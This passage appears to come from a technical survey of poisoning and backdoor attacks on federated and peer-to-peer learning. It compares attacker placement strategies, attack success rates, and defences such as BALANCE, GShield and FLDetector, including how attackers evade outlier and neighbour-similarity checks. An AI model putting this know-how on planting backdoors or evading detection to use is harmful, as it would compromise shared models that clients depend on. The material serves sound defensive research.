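Averages over all clients can hide severe damage to a few, so Lai and colleagues measured attack success on each honest client's own test data. They ranked and grouped the clients by the sum of clean accuracy and attack success, then compared the labels in each group's data with those in the attackers' pooled data. A similarity of 1 would mean that the two cumulative label distributions are identical. The table shows their results for FEMNIST.

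| Honest clients | Similarity to attackers' data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| Next 24% | 0.91 | 67.1% |
| Next 25% | 0.90 | 58.2% |
| Remaining half | 0.85 | 31.6% |

The average across all these clients is about 47%, which isn't typical of either the top group or the bottom half. Attack success falls down the table partly because of how the clients are ranked, but the ranking doesn't explain why similarity also falls. The fall in similarity suggests that an attacker who can't reach a target should look for clients whose data resembles the target's. So the choice of source can matter even when a server treats all clients equally.

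Lai and colleagues' measure of success may exaggerate these differences. Their formula counts every test example with the trigger, including those already in the attacker's chosen class, so a client with many such examples would have a high score even without a backdoor. On tweets labelled positive or negative, a perfectly accurate clean model would score about 50% if the two classes were equally common.

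### How personalisation brings the distinction back

Personalised federated learning starts from shared knowledge but gives each client a model suited to its own data. The simplest method is local fine-tuning, in which each client trains the shared model a little further and keeps the result.

Suppose the six clinics share the average of their one-number models, and poison at A moves A's own best value by one unit. The shared model moves by $1/6$ for everyone. Each clinic then trains privately until it has covered half the distance from the shared model to its own best value. The final models move by

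$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac16+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac{7}{12}\ \text{ at A},\qquad \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac16=\tfrac1{12}\ \text{ at each other clinic}$$

After private training, poison inside the target does seven times as much damage as poison elsewhere, whereas before it the damage was equal. Clinic A's fine-tuning trains on the poisoned data again, while the other clinics partly recover by training on clean data.

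Private layers, like the heads in the Zurich thesis, have a similar effect, because any damage to them stays with the poisoned client.

Grouping clients into clusters also limits the spread. If A, B and C share one model and D, E and F share another, poison at A moves the models at B and C by $1/3$ and leaves the other three unaffected. The attacker reaches fewer clinics but does twice as much damage to B and C as under a single average. Lai and colleagues did not test clusters, but they found that COLLAPOIS became slightly less successful as the data grew more diverse in MetaFed, where clients learn from neighbours with common knowledge. They attribute this to clients having fewer similar neighbours through which the backdoor could spread.

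Personalisation protects less against backdoors than the one-number example suggests. A target's clean data contains few or no triggers, so a backdoored model can fit that data perfectly, leaving fine-tuning no error to correct. On FEMNIST, Lai and colleagues found that ordinary data poisoning and other older attacks worked poorly against FedDC, a personalised method that corrects for the drift between local and shared models, but COLLAPOIS reached an average success rate of 91%. They attribute this to COLLAPOIS drawing the models into a region around $X$ where they also perform well on clean data, so local training does little to move them out.

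Attackers can also design backdoors to get past private layers. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which private layers resisted several backdoors, and *FL-PLAS* (2025) proposes sharing only some layers as a defence. But the BapFL attack puts its backdoor in the part of the network that turns images into features and does not alter the final classifier. In Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' tests without a defence, BapFL succeeded on 64% to 96% of triggered images. PFedBA, which adjusts the trigger so that learning the backdoor resembles learning the main task, succeeded on 97% to 100%.

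Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' own defence, BDPFL, gives each client a private model as well as the shared one. The two models learn from each other's outputs, with less weight on the deeper layers, where they expect backdoors to travel. The client also compares maps of the image regions that influence each model, since a backdoored model tends to concentrate on the trigger. BDPFL reduced attack success to 1–6% against BapFL and PFedBA. Against the split trigger, the version without the maps lowered success from 76–82% to 13–16%, and adding the maps brought it below 5%. A private model can therefore protect a client well if the client limits what it learns from the shared one.

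### When clients adapt without labels

The argument that a target relearns from clean data depends on that data having correct labels, but some systems keep adapting after deployment, using whatever unlabelled inputs arrive. In *FedPoisonTTP*, Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025) attacked ten clients that adapted image classifiers this way and shared the results. Their threat model describes a single malicious client, but in their main experiment they used five and poisoned half of each one's inputs.

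The images came from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes with noise, blur and other corruptions added. The clients adapted with either Tent, which makes a model's predictions more confident, or CoTTA, which updates more of the model. The table shows accuracy under attack, both when clients adapted alone and when a server averaged their models. For poisoned clients, the accuracy covers only their clean images.

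| Images and method | Honest, alone | Honest, sharing | Poisoned, alone | Poisoned, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, Tent | 81.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA | 78.5% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C, Tent | 67.2% | 55.2% | 52.9% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA | 61.7% | 50.7% | 48.2% | 51.2% |

Sharing one model lowered the honest clients' scores by 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C. It raised the poisoned clients' scores by 1 to 3 points, because clean updates from other clients diluted the poison. On CIFAR-100-C, the honest clients scored slightly lower than the poisoned ones, so their clean data gave them no advantage.

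Iftee and colleagues measure the damage against a run with no attack, which makes the damage look larger. With CoTTA, honest clients that adapted alone also scored 3 to 5 points below that run, even though no poison could have reached them. The difference in score between honest clients that adapt alone and those that share is a better measure of indirect harm.

Two personalised ways of combining models, pFedGraph and FedAMP, did not help. Both give each client its own mixture of the others' models, weighted towards similar clients, but honest accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of plain averaging. This may be because the attack makes poisoned images resemble clean ones in the network's internal features.

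This resemblance also affected how the damage was spread across clients. In the CIFAR-100-C tests with Tent, adding it to the attack lowered honest clients' accuracy from 58.3% to 55.2% and raised poisoned clients' accuracy from 52.2% to 56.1%. The design of the poison can therefore shift harm from poisoned clients to honest ones even when its placement stays the same.

When Iftee and colleagues cut the batch size from 200 images to 10, the number of sharing rounds rose from 75 to 1,500, and accuracy on CIFAR-100-C under attack fell from 63.5% to 47.0%. More frequent sharing gives poison more chances to spread, but small batches can also make adaptation less reliable without an attack, so this test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the extra rounds.

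Iftee and colleagues also conclude that adding poison at existing malicious clients does more harm than adding malicious clients, which seems to contradict the language-model results. Adding malicious clients, each with half its inputs poisoned, lowered overall accuracy by up to 8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 17 on CIFAR-100-C. Raising the poisoned share at five malicious clients lowered it by about 17 and 30 points respectively. But overall accuracy includes the poisoned clients, which concentrated poison affects directly, so these figures don't show which strategy harms honest clients more.

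## Experiments on which nodes to corrupt in a peer-to-peer network

The experiments on attacker placement in peer-to-peer networks measure only the harm to honest nodes, so they compare indirect placements with each other and don't test direct placement. The attacker has no particular target and wants to harm as many honest nodes as possible by corrupting a few others.

In theory, the best nodes to corrupt are those that pass on most of their poison but send little of it to each other. Researchers have mostly tried two simpler rules, either corrupting the best-connected nodes or spreading the corrupted nodes apart.

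### Taking the best-connected nodes

Two years before DROP, Syros, Yar and colleagues planted a backdoor in networks of 60 nodes that were learning to recognise handwritten digits (*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, 2023). The attacker controlled three nodes, chosen either at random or by one of four measures of a node's position in the network.

Three of the measures depend only on a node's neighbours. For a node with $n$ neighbours and $t$ links among those neighbours, they are:

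| Measure | Formula | Four neighbours, none linked to each other | Four neighbours, all linked to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | $n$ | 4 | 4 |
| Effective network size | $n-2t/n$ | 4 | 1 |
| Clustering coefficient | $2t/(n(n-1))$ | 0 | 1 |

Effective network size is high for nodes that bridge separate groups, and the clustering coefficient is high for nodes inside a close-knit group. An attacker who picks the most clustered nodes hopes the poison will build up among neighbours that are linked to each other. The remaining measure, PageRank, depends on the whole network and gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes link to it. When every link runs both ways, PageRank is roughly proportional to degree, so the two usually pick similar nodes.

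When the models had reached 90% or 93% accuracy on clean images, choosing nodes by degree, effective network size or PageRank made the backdoor about twice as successful as choosing them at random. By 97% accuracy this advantage had disappeared, and the backdoor worked very well whichever nodes the attacker controlled. Good placement therefore made the attack succeed sooner, which matters if training stops early.

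Each attacker had the trigger in half of its images and also multiplied its updates by ten, which is model poisoning. The attackers' strength may be why position eventually stopped mattering. But on CIFAR-10, with 30 nodes, a backdoor also succeeded from a single well-placed node that had the trigger in only 0.5% of its images and didn't amplify its updates.

The averages in this study include the attackers' own models, while the other experiments count only honest nodes. With three attackers among 60 nodes, including them can add at most five percentage points to the success rate.

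Syros and colleagues also compared types of network, choosing the attackers by PageRank each time. The backdoor was most effective in a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few. They attribute this to the hubs, but the scale-free network also had many more links, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hubs from that of density. Its nodes averaged 19.2 neighbours, compared with 12.0 in the small-world network (local links plus some shortcuts) and 5.5 in the random one.

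An attacker who could see only 12 of the 60 nodes eventually did almost as well as one who could see all of them. With evenly distributed data, the full view gave a more successful backdoor at every accuracy level compared, but after training converged, the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time with the full view and 98% with the partial view.

### Spreading the attackers apart

Piaseczny and colleagues tested the opposite rule on networks of 25 nodes, five of them attackers, trained to classify pictures of clothing. In every round, each attacker shifted the pixels of its training images in the direction that raised its model's loss, trained on the altered images and sent out the resulting model. This is close to ordinary data poisoning, except that the attackers recalculated the poison each round and ignored their neighbours' models.

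The placement method, MaxSpAN-FL, first builds a region around every node by adding the nearest nodes until the region holds its share of the network, about five nodes in these experiments. It picks the first attacker at random, then repeatedly adds the node whose region overlaps least with those of the attackers already chosen. An extended version then lets attackers move to more central neighbours, with a probability that depends on the network's structure.

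They compared both versions with random choice and with taking the nodes of highest eigenvector centrality, in three families of networks:

- In geometric networks, nodes sit at random points in a square and link to others within a certain radius. These resemble wireless devices.
- In Erdős–Rényi networks, every possible link exists with the same probability.
- In preferential-attachment networks, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, which produces hubs.

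In the sparsest geometric networks, with similar data at every node, the honest nodes' final accuracy was 19.9% with hopping, 20.6% with plain spreading, 21.4% with random attackers and 34.3% with central ones. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so central nodes were clearly the worst choice. Plain spreading lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points more than random choice did, and hopping by 1.5 points more.

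That advantage also varied between versions of the study. The earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2023), reported 19.6% for plain spreading and 22.3% for random choice, a difference of 2.7 points.

The 2025 paper's headline result, an improvement of up to 678.6%, comes from geometric networks with two attackers instead of five, and it uses a different measure. Piaseczny and colleagues added up the accuracy lost in every training epoch since the attack began, then compared the best placement's total with the runner-up's. Hopping attackers caused nearly eight times as much cumulative loss as the next-best placement. The percentage doesn't show how large either loss was. If honest nodes lost half a percentage point of accuracy per epoch under the runner-up, they would have lost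 about four points per epoch under the hopping attackers.

With five attackers in networks of the same size and radius, spreading them out beat random choice by 17.2% on this cumulative measure. This was partly because the spread-out attackers worked faster. They pushed accuracy to its lowest point by about epoch 60, a level the other placements hadn't reached by epoch 100.

In the Erdős–Rényi networks, all placements worked about equally well, presumably because such networks have few distinctive positions. In the sparsest preferential-attachment networks, corrupting the central nodes worked slightly better, leaving final accuracy at 19.3%, compared with 20.4% for hopping and 21.1% for random choice.

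### Denser networks and failing links

The gaps between placements shrank as the Erdős–Rényi networks became denser. Plain spreading beat the next-best placement by about 9% on the cumulative measure when 10% of possible links existed, but the differences nearly vanished at 50%. We should expect this, because placement would make no difference if every node could reach every other directly.

The other families don't follow this pattern. In geometric networks, spreading out the corrupted nodes did 17.2% better than choosing them at random at a radius of 0.2, 1.8% worse at 0.4 and 21.8% better at 0.6. About 62% of random pairs of points in a unit square are within 0.6 of each other. If all those pairs were linked, the densest geometric networks had more links than the Erdős–Rényi networks in which placement hardly mattered. In preferential-attachment networks, central nodes were best at the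 lowest density, random nodes at the middle one and spread-out nodes at the highest. Placement could still matter in networks with dense centres and sparse outer regions, but the reversals may also be partly noise. Each setting used 20 randomly generated networks.

The network can also change after the attacker chooses which nodes to corrupt. Piaseczny and colleagues tested this by removing some nodes and links after the choice was made, then training on the rest. In geometric networks, the final accuracy under hopping attackers rose from 21.9% with few failures to 27.6% with many, so the attack grew weaker, though spreading the attackers out remained the best rule. In preferential-attachment networks, choosing nodes at random gave the lowest final accuracy in all but the mildest setting. These networks were so sparse that losing a few links could split them and cut carefully placed attackers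 off from their victims.

Syros and colleagues found that missing updates generally helped the attacker while accuracy was still at 80% or 90%. The two results may not conflict. In their test, honest nodes missed some neighbours' updates, which left fewer clean models to dilute the poison. They also compared runs at equal accuracy instead of after equal time. If missing updates slow ordinary learning, the backdoor has had more rounds to spread by the time the models reach 90%.

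### Six networks of similar density

Gabrielli and Tolomei avoided unequal density by building six kinds of network that all averaged four to five neighbours per node. Each had 50 nodes, including five attackers, and trained on handwritten digits for 30 rounds. Every node had similar data.

- The ring of cliques has ten groups of five nodes. Everyone within a group is linked, and a single link joins each group to the next.
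- The dragonfly has the same ten groups, but each group has links to four others.
- The scale-free network has hubs, as in the earlier studies.
- The community network has five loosely connected groups of ten, with some nodes much better connected than others.
- The core–periphery network has a dense core of ten nodes and 40 peripheral nodes with few links.
- The geometric network links nodes that are close together.

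The experiments compared several ways to choose which nodes to corrupt: at random, by one of three centrality measures, by simply spreading the attackers across the network, and by maximising Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI), the average exposure of honest nodes to the attackers. One of the centrality measures, betweenness, counts how often a node lies on the shortest route between two others.

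To cause general damage, each attacker shifted the model it sent by a large amount, always in the same direction. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the honest nodes lost. The last column gives results for the BPI method that improves its choice of nodes by swapping them.

| Network | Random | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Spread apart | BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
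| Ring of cliques | 18.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Dragonfly | 19.8 | 19.9 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| Communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Core–periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Geometric | 15.2 | 15.3 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 20.6 |

The backdoor attack used only data poisoning. Each attacker stamped a white square on 20% of its images, relabelled them as zeros and trained as usual. The next table shows the percentage of test images with the square that the honest nodes misclassified as zeros.

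| Network | Random | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector | Spread apart | BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 38.6 | 37.0 | 37.0 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Dragonfly | 41.4 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 32.6 | 46.0 | 45.3 |
| Scale-free | 19.7 | 49.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 34.3 | 59.5 |
| Communities | 27.2 | 56.0 | 53.4 | 47.1 | 29.7 | 64.7 |
| Core–periphery | 17.0 | 50.4 | 54.2 | 46.6 | 31.9 | 60.6 |
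| Geometric | 32.3 | 29.3 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 35.6 | 48.9 |

Among the simple rules, corrupting nodes with high degree or betweenness works best when some nodes are much better connected than others, as in the scale-free, community and core–periphery networks. Spreading the corrupted nodes out works better when connections are more even or follow geography.

In the core–periphery network, a core node has about 11 neighbours on average and a peripheral node fewer than three. Under the averaging rule these experiments used, a core node with 11 neighbours, none of which has more neighbours than it does, keeps only 1/12 of its own model in each round and passes on the rest. A peripheral node linked to two such core nodes keeps 10/12. Both nodes have the same total influence, but most of the peripheral node's influence goes to its own model instead of its neighbours'. A random choice of five nodes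 includes only one core node on average, which explains why random placement did so badly in this network.

In the ring of cliques, by contrast, every node has four or five neighbours, so degree is little help in choosing which nodes to corrupt. Having attackers in different parts of the ring matters instead. Sakarvadia and colleagues saw a related effect with harmless data in networks made of three communities. Unusual examples from one node spread less well to the other two communities when there were fewer links between communities.

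Eigenvector centrality was never the best rule in either table. The nodes it ranks highest tend to be next to each other. In the geometric network, choosing nodes by this rule did even worse than choosing them at random, as it had in the experiments of Piaseczny and colleagues.

BPI placements caused the largest average damage in every row except the dragonfly backdoor, where spreading was ahead by 0.7 points. But an attacker who knew the best simple rule for each row would have come close, with an average accuracy loss of 20.0 points, compared with 20.9 for BPI, and an average backdoor success of 47%, compared with 54%. Many of these differences are within the uncertainty of five runs. The clearest gain is in the geometric network, where BPI raised backdoor success from 36% to 49%. BPI placements also kept their advantage against BALANCE, a defence that filters suspicious models.

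### Why position matters more for a backdoor

On average across the six networks, replacing random attacker placement with BPI placement increased the accuracy loss by 30% and backdoor success by 83%. In the core–periphery network, the accuracy loss rose from 13.1 to 20.8 points and backdoor success from 17.0% to 60.6%.

Gabrielli and Tolomei explain that a backdoor is a small addition to an otherwise normal model and survives only a few links from its source. In the much stronger general attack, the attackers added a vector each round that was 64 times as long as their own model's initial parameter vector. An honest node that gave such a message a weight of only 1% would still move by 0.64 times the length of that initial vector. The attack therefore harmed distant nodes too, even when the attackers were badly placed.

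Under the general attack, the BPI placements did similar damage on very different networks, between 20.5 and 21.3 points. This fits the theory that every set of five attackers emits the same total influence and that good placement only reduces how much of it is wasted. Backdoor success under BPI varied much more, from 44% to 65%. Success on each image is all or nothing, so a node with slightly too little of the backdoor may still classify nearly every triggered image correctly. That would make backdoor success sensitive to which nodes the poison reaches, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

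Other studies also show backdoors weakening with distance. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) tested one attacker in a 16-node network. The backdoor eventually worked on more than 80% of triggered images at the attacker's direct neighbours and just over 60% on average across honest nodes. *DBA-DFL* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gave several attackers different pieces of one trigger and found that the attack's success rate dropped considerably when the attackers were unevenly spread over the network.

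This fading may be partly due to the small number of training rounds. Honest training does little to remove a backdoor once it has arrived, and later rounds can keep adding to it. This could explain why placement made a large difference after 30 rounds in these experiments, while every placement succeeded almost completely in the longer runs of Syros and colleagues. Their networks were also denser and their attackers amplified the updates, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason. Running the unamplified backdoor for several hundred rounds in the six sparse networks would help show how much the number of rounds matters.

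The comparison between the two attacks also has a weakness, because the general attack used model poisoning and the backdoor used data poisoning. They therefore differed in method and strength as well as purpose. An attacker who lowers general accuracy using only poisoned data might depend on position as much as the backdoor attacker did. The backdoor table is more relevant for judging the placement of poisoned data.

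### Where the studies disagree

The findings conflict mainly on networks with hubs. With five attackers among 50 nodes in a scale-free network, Gabrielli and Tolomei found that spreading the attackers out did less damage than placing them by any of the centrality rules. Piaseczny and colleagues found that corrupting central nodes worked best in small preferential-attachment networks, but that with more attackers, spreading them out worked at least as well.

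The results may differ partly because the two studies tested different versions of spreading. Gabrielli and Tolomei describe a rule that matches plain MaxSpAN-FL, without the hops to central neighbours. Hopping should help most where hubs exist, and it increased the cumulative damage by up to 16% over plain spreading in preferential-attachment networks with 50 nodes and five attackers. The networks also differed. Each new node in Gabrielli and Tolomei's scale-free network attached to two existing nodes, and the sparsest networks of Piaseczny and colleagues were sparser than that.

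The studies also disagree about how much weaker an attack is when the attacker picks nodes at random rather than deliberately. Random choice reduced the damage to final accuracy by less than two points in the main tests of Piaseczny and colleagues, but by up to 7.7 points in those of Gabrielli and Tolomei. Piaseczny and colleagues corrupted a fifth of all nodes, twice the share in the other study, and trained for longer. With that many attackers, most honest nodes probably have one nearby wherever the attackers are placed, and a long run gives the poison time to reach the rest.

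Corrupting hubs can do serious harm even when honest nodes don't use plain averaging. *Impact of Network Topology on Byzantine Resilience in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Bhattacharya, Helo and Siegel, 2024) used networks of 128 nodes to test two rules designed to limit the influence of false models. Under one of these rules, attackers who sent random numbers from a randomly chosen 30% of nodes lowered accuracy from 95% to 87%. When the attackers held the best-connected 25% of nodes in a scale-free network, accuracy under the same rule fell to 5%. But holding only the top 5% of nodes did no measurable harm. Such rules generally rely on honest models outnumbering false ones, and a large group of hubs can probably outnumber the honest neighbours of many nodes.

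### How far the results apply

All these experiments used small image datasets, and most gave every node similar data. When Piaseczny and colleagues gave each node only three of the ten kinds of clothing, the differences between placements narrowed. In the experiments by Syros and colleagues, uneven data made the results so variable that it affected the backdoor more than restricting the attacker's view did. Among hospitals or phone users with very different records, the attacker's position could therefore matter less than the tables suggest, or its effect could depend on whose data the attacker holds.

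In most experiments, the attacker knew the whole network, and the network stayed fixed during training. Some tests gave the attacker only a partial view and others let links fail, but none did both, and none covered a network that keeps changing. Every node was also equally easy to corrupt, which may not be true of the hubs in a real network.

The best nodes to corrupt for harming the whole network may be poor choices for harming one chosen victim, as in the line of five clinics. Syros and colleagues leave attacks on a particular client or group of clients to future work, and neither of the other two placement studies tested one.

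## Tests of detection: what each placement leaves for a defender to find

The main three-way comparison, by Sun and colleagues, measured damage but not detection. Zhao and colleagues report no detection or false-alarm rates either. The common claim that indirect poison is stealthier therefore has to rest on the definitions of the placements and on detection tests that researchers ran for other reasons.

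The definitions do settle where a defender would have to look:

| Check | Direct | Indirect | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the targets' records | Poison in every target | No poison | Poison in at least one target |
| Watch the targets' accuracy | Any damage shows | Any damage shows | Any damage shows |
| Test updates for outliers | Targets send the odd updates | Other nodes send them | Both send them |
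| Watch the learned relationships | The targets' links may change | Other nodes' links may change | Both may change |
| Trace an error to its source | Leads to a target | Leads to another node | Leads to both |

None of this measures how often a defender would recognise the evidence, and nobody appears to have tried any of the five checks against all three placements. Some detection papers use "hybrid" in senses unrelated to placement. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, a hybrid attack is one in which different malicious clients use different methods, and Zhang and colleagues use the word for attacks that combine bad data with false updates.

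### Looking at the targets themselves

Inspecting a target's records is useless against indirect poison. Under direct placement, the owner's chance of finding the poison depends mostly on how much there is. At the 20% level that Sun and colleagues used, a random sample of 20 records includes some poison more than 97% of the time. A backdoor can need far less poison. In one test by Syros and colleagues, only 0.5% of a node's images contained the trigger, so a random sample of 20 would include one about 10% of the time.

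The owner also has to recognise a bad record when they see it. Zhao and colleagues kept their injected samples within the same size limit as the clean data, so a search for extreme values would not find them. Under hybrid placement, clean records at one target are no evidence that the other targets' records are clean. If the attacker poisons clinics A, B and D to harm A, B and C, someone inspecting C's records will find no poison there, even though A and B have it.

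The same inspection at the source nodes could find indirect poison too, unless the attacker owns them, for example through fake accounts.

A defender can monitor accuracy more easily than individual records. In *BRFID* (2026), three clients trained a network intrusion detector, each contributing 100 decision trees to a shared vote. One client's data had flipped labels. At a poison rate of 60%, the accuracy of that client's own model fell from 0.9996 to 0.8433, while the accuracy of the shared vote changed by at most 0.02 percentage points because the 200 honest trees outvoted the poisoned client's 100. Much as in the Zurich thesis, the damage was obvious only in the poisoned client's own model.

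That test used a shared set of clean examples. A clinic with contaminated records might take its test examples from the same records, so the wrong labels would match the model's wrong answers. A direct attack could therefore leave the target's measured accuracy high. Under indirect placement, the target still has clean data to test on.

How small a loss can a target notice? If the normal error rate is $p$, a rise of $d$ equals two standard errors when the number of test examples is about

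$$n=\frac{4p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

In Sun and colleagues' minefield results, the normal error was 5.7%. Direct placement raised it by 8.0 percentage points, and a target would need about 34 test examples to notice the change. Noticing the 1.7-point rise from indirect placement would take about 740. Zhao and colleagues had between 89 and 138 examples for each minefield. A target with that much data from a single field could detect the direct attack but would probably miss the indirect one.

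But indirect attacks are harder to notice this way only because they do less damage. An indirect attack that raised the target's error by eight points would be just as visible in the target's accuracy as a direct attack that did the same. This check misses backdoors under every placement, because they barely change accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### Comparing every node's updates

A server that receives updates from all the clients can look for ones that don't fit. Indirect placement doesn't hide an attacker from this check. If the poison is at clinics D, E and F, those clinics send the odd updates, and the server examines them along with everyone else's. Detection depends on how many poisoned sources there are and how far their updates differ from honest ones, whether or not the sources are also targets.

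Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, built such a test for flipped labels. During the opening rounds, the server groups clients by the direction of their updates and treats the larger, denser group as honest. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of that group's similarity scores. Later, it accepts a client with score $s$ only if $|s-\mu|/\sigma$ is below a chosen limit. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, a limit of two would exclude about 5% of honest updates even with no attacker present.

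The method worked well on network-traffic data from CIC-Darknet2020. With a quarter of the clients malicious and five opening rounds, the final model still recognised 77% of the class under attack, compared with less than 1% under four other defences. On clothing images the gap was much smaller, 92% against 81–89%. These figures measure how much damage the defence prevented, but Sameera and colleagues don't report how many clients it wrongly excluded. The method also requires that no attackers take part in the opening rounds. A clinic whose records were bad before training began would violate that requirement and could become part of the baseline.

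Other tests measure how often clients are misclassified. In *FLAegis* (2025), SignGuard, which compares the signs of the numbers in each update, classified 85–90% of clients correctly when some had flipped labels. In the same experiments, one result with no malicious clients was about 80%, meaning that roughly one honest client in five was wrongly flagged. *FIDELIS* (2025) reports about 95–100% on its detection measures, with a quarter of clients malicious and at least six epochs of training. These measures include the F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms. An F1 score of 0.95 with every malicious client caught would mean false alarms for about 3.5% of honest clients.

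Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attackers are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server catches all ten. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, it also accuses 198 honest clients, so only about one in 21 accusations is correct. At 3.5%, it accuses about 35 honest clients, and more than three quarters of the accusations are still wrong. Most experiments hide this problem because they make a fifth or a quarter of the clients malicious.

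Some detectors check whether clients follow the training procedure instead of looking for unusual updates. FLDetector, a method from 2022, flags clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, on the theory that an attacker who invents updates will not behave like someone training on real data. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, argue that it fundamentally cannot detect data poisoning, because a client with bad data trains normally. Their own results are mixed. In one test, a fifth of the clients trained on data with a trigger and sent their updates without amplifying them, which is plain data poisoning. On handwritten digits, FLDetector missed only 5% of these clients and wrongly accused 3.8% of honest ones. On tweets, it missed all of them and accused 97.5% of honest clients, so it separated the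 two groups almost perfectly but flagged the wrong one. Bad data can evidently leave a pattern over time, but a defender can't count on knowing which group is malicious.

The number of clients an attacker uses affects which tests can detect the attack. FoolsGold, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues describe, gives less weight to clients whose updates are unusually similar, because attackers with a common purpose tend to push the model in the same direction, while honest clients with varied data do not. This can expose an attack from many nodes, but a lone attacker has no accomplice whose updates would match its own. Zhang and colleagues observe that outlier tests, by contrast, weaken when the deviations are small, as they may be when an attacker spreads a little poison over many clients. Attackers who know which test the server uses can often shape their updates to get past it,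 though this reduces the damage they do.

### Poisoned tasks that begin to look alike

A defender can also monitor the relationship matrix in systems that learn one. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for strong positive correlations, which usually formed among the tasks they poisoned. This is probably the best-known detection result on placement, although it came from looking at pictures of the matrices, not from testing a detector.

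The experiment used three sets of sources on each of two datasets, with injected data equal to 30% of the clean data at each source. In the robot arm dataset, the targets were tasks 1 to 3, and the three sets of sources were tasks 2 to 5, 3 to 6 and 4 to 7. In the minefield dataset, the targets were tasks 1 to 15, and the sources were three overlapping sets of 15 tasks, starting at tasks 5, 11 and 15.

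Zhao and colleagues call all of these attacks hybrid, but the robot-arm set of tasks 4 to 7 contains no target, so by their own definition that attack is indirect. The last minefield set contains only one target. They report the same correlation for these sets, which suggests that poisoned tasks show it whether or not they are targets. If so, it could help a defender find indirect sources whose victims hold clean data. They don't explain the correlation, but one likely reason is that the algorithm shapes all the poison to harm the same targets, which may push the source models in related directions.

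Strong correlation in the learned matrix has serious limits as an alarm, because it is normal in these systems. The matrix is learned because the nodes are related. The two robot-arm tasks whose correlation changed sign under attack were already at $-0.99$ on clean data. An alarm would also need a threshold, and Zhao and colleagues don't propose one or count how often clean tasks would exceed one. A defender who has a matrix from before the attack could look for changes instead, but ordinary changes in the data can also move correlations.

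The poisoned group was also very large. Fifteen of the 29 minefields were sources, and they form 105 of the 406 pairs of tasks, so their high correlations show up as a clear block in a picture. Three sources would form only three pairs, and a single source would form none. The experiment didn't include smaller amounts of poison, poison at every target and nowhere else, or unoptimised poison, so we don't know whether the pattern distinguishes one placement from another.

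Zhao and colleagues propose using the correlations to decide whose data to examine, perhaps by hand. If any tasks turn out to be malicious, the defender would examine the tasks most closely related to them next. This seems sensible, because a false alarm would lead to an inspection rather than the expulsion of an honest node. In a federated system, the server would have to ask each suspected node to check its own records.

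### When each node judges its neighbours

Without a server, nobody sees all the updates. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) points out that a node in a peer-to-peer network sees only its own neighbourhood, and that most defences there check whether a neighbour's model is similar to the node's own.

BALANCE, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, is a clear example. After local training in round $t$ of $T$, node $i$ accepts the model of its neighbour $j$ only if

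$$\|\theta_i-\theta_j\|\le \gamma\,e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\|\theta_i\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two models, and $\|\theta_i\|$ is the length of the node's own parameter vector. $\gamma$ sets how strict the rule is at the start, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly it tightens. With the default values, 0.3 and 1, a neighbour's model may differ by up to 30% of $\|\theta_i\|$ at first and 11% at the end. The node averages the models it accepts, then mixes the result equally with its own. Fang and colleagues warn that a limit that tightens too fast makes nodes reject honest neighbours. They report the resulting loss of accuracy but no false-alarm rate.

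In tests of BALANCE with 20 nodes, four of them malicious, the backdoor never worked on more than 1% of the relevant images at any honest node, either on a ring or on a random graph. But the attackers had multiplied their models by 20, which makes them easy to recognise by their distance from honest models. The tests with poisoned data alone are less informative than they look, because flipping labels on handwritten digits left even plain averaging at the same 10% error as no attack, so BALANCE had no damage to prevent.

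Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the experiment in 2026 with an ordinary backdoor, in which the attackers only altered their data. They ran it once with the attackers where Fang and colleagues had put them and once at the positions that their influence score selected:

| Network | Original positions | Selected positions |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

The figures are average backdoor success at the honest nodes. Only the attackers' positions differ between the columns, so this is strong evidence that a defence can look good because the attackers in the test are badly placed. In a longer test with false models instead of bad data, the selected positions also reduced the honest nodes' accuracy much more.

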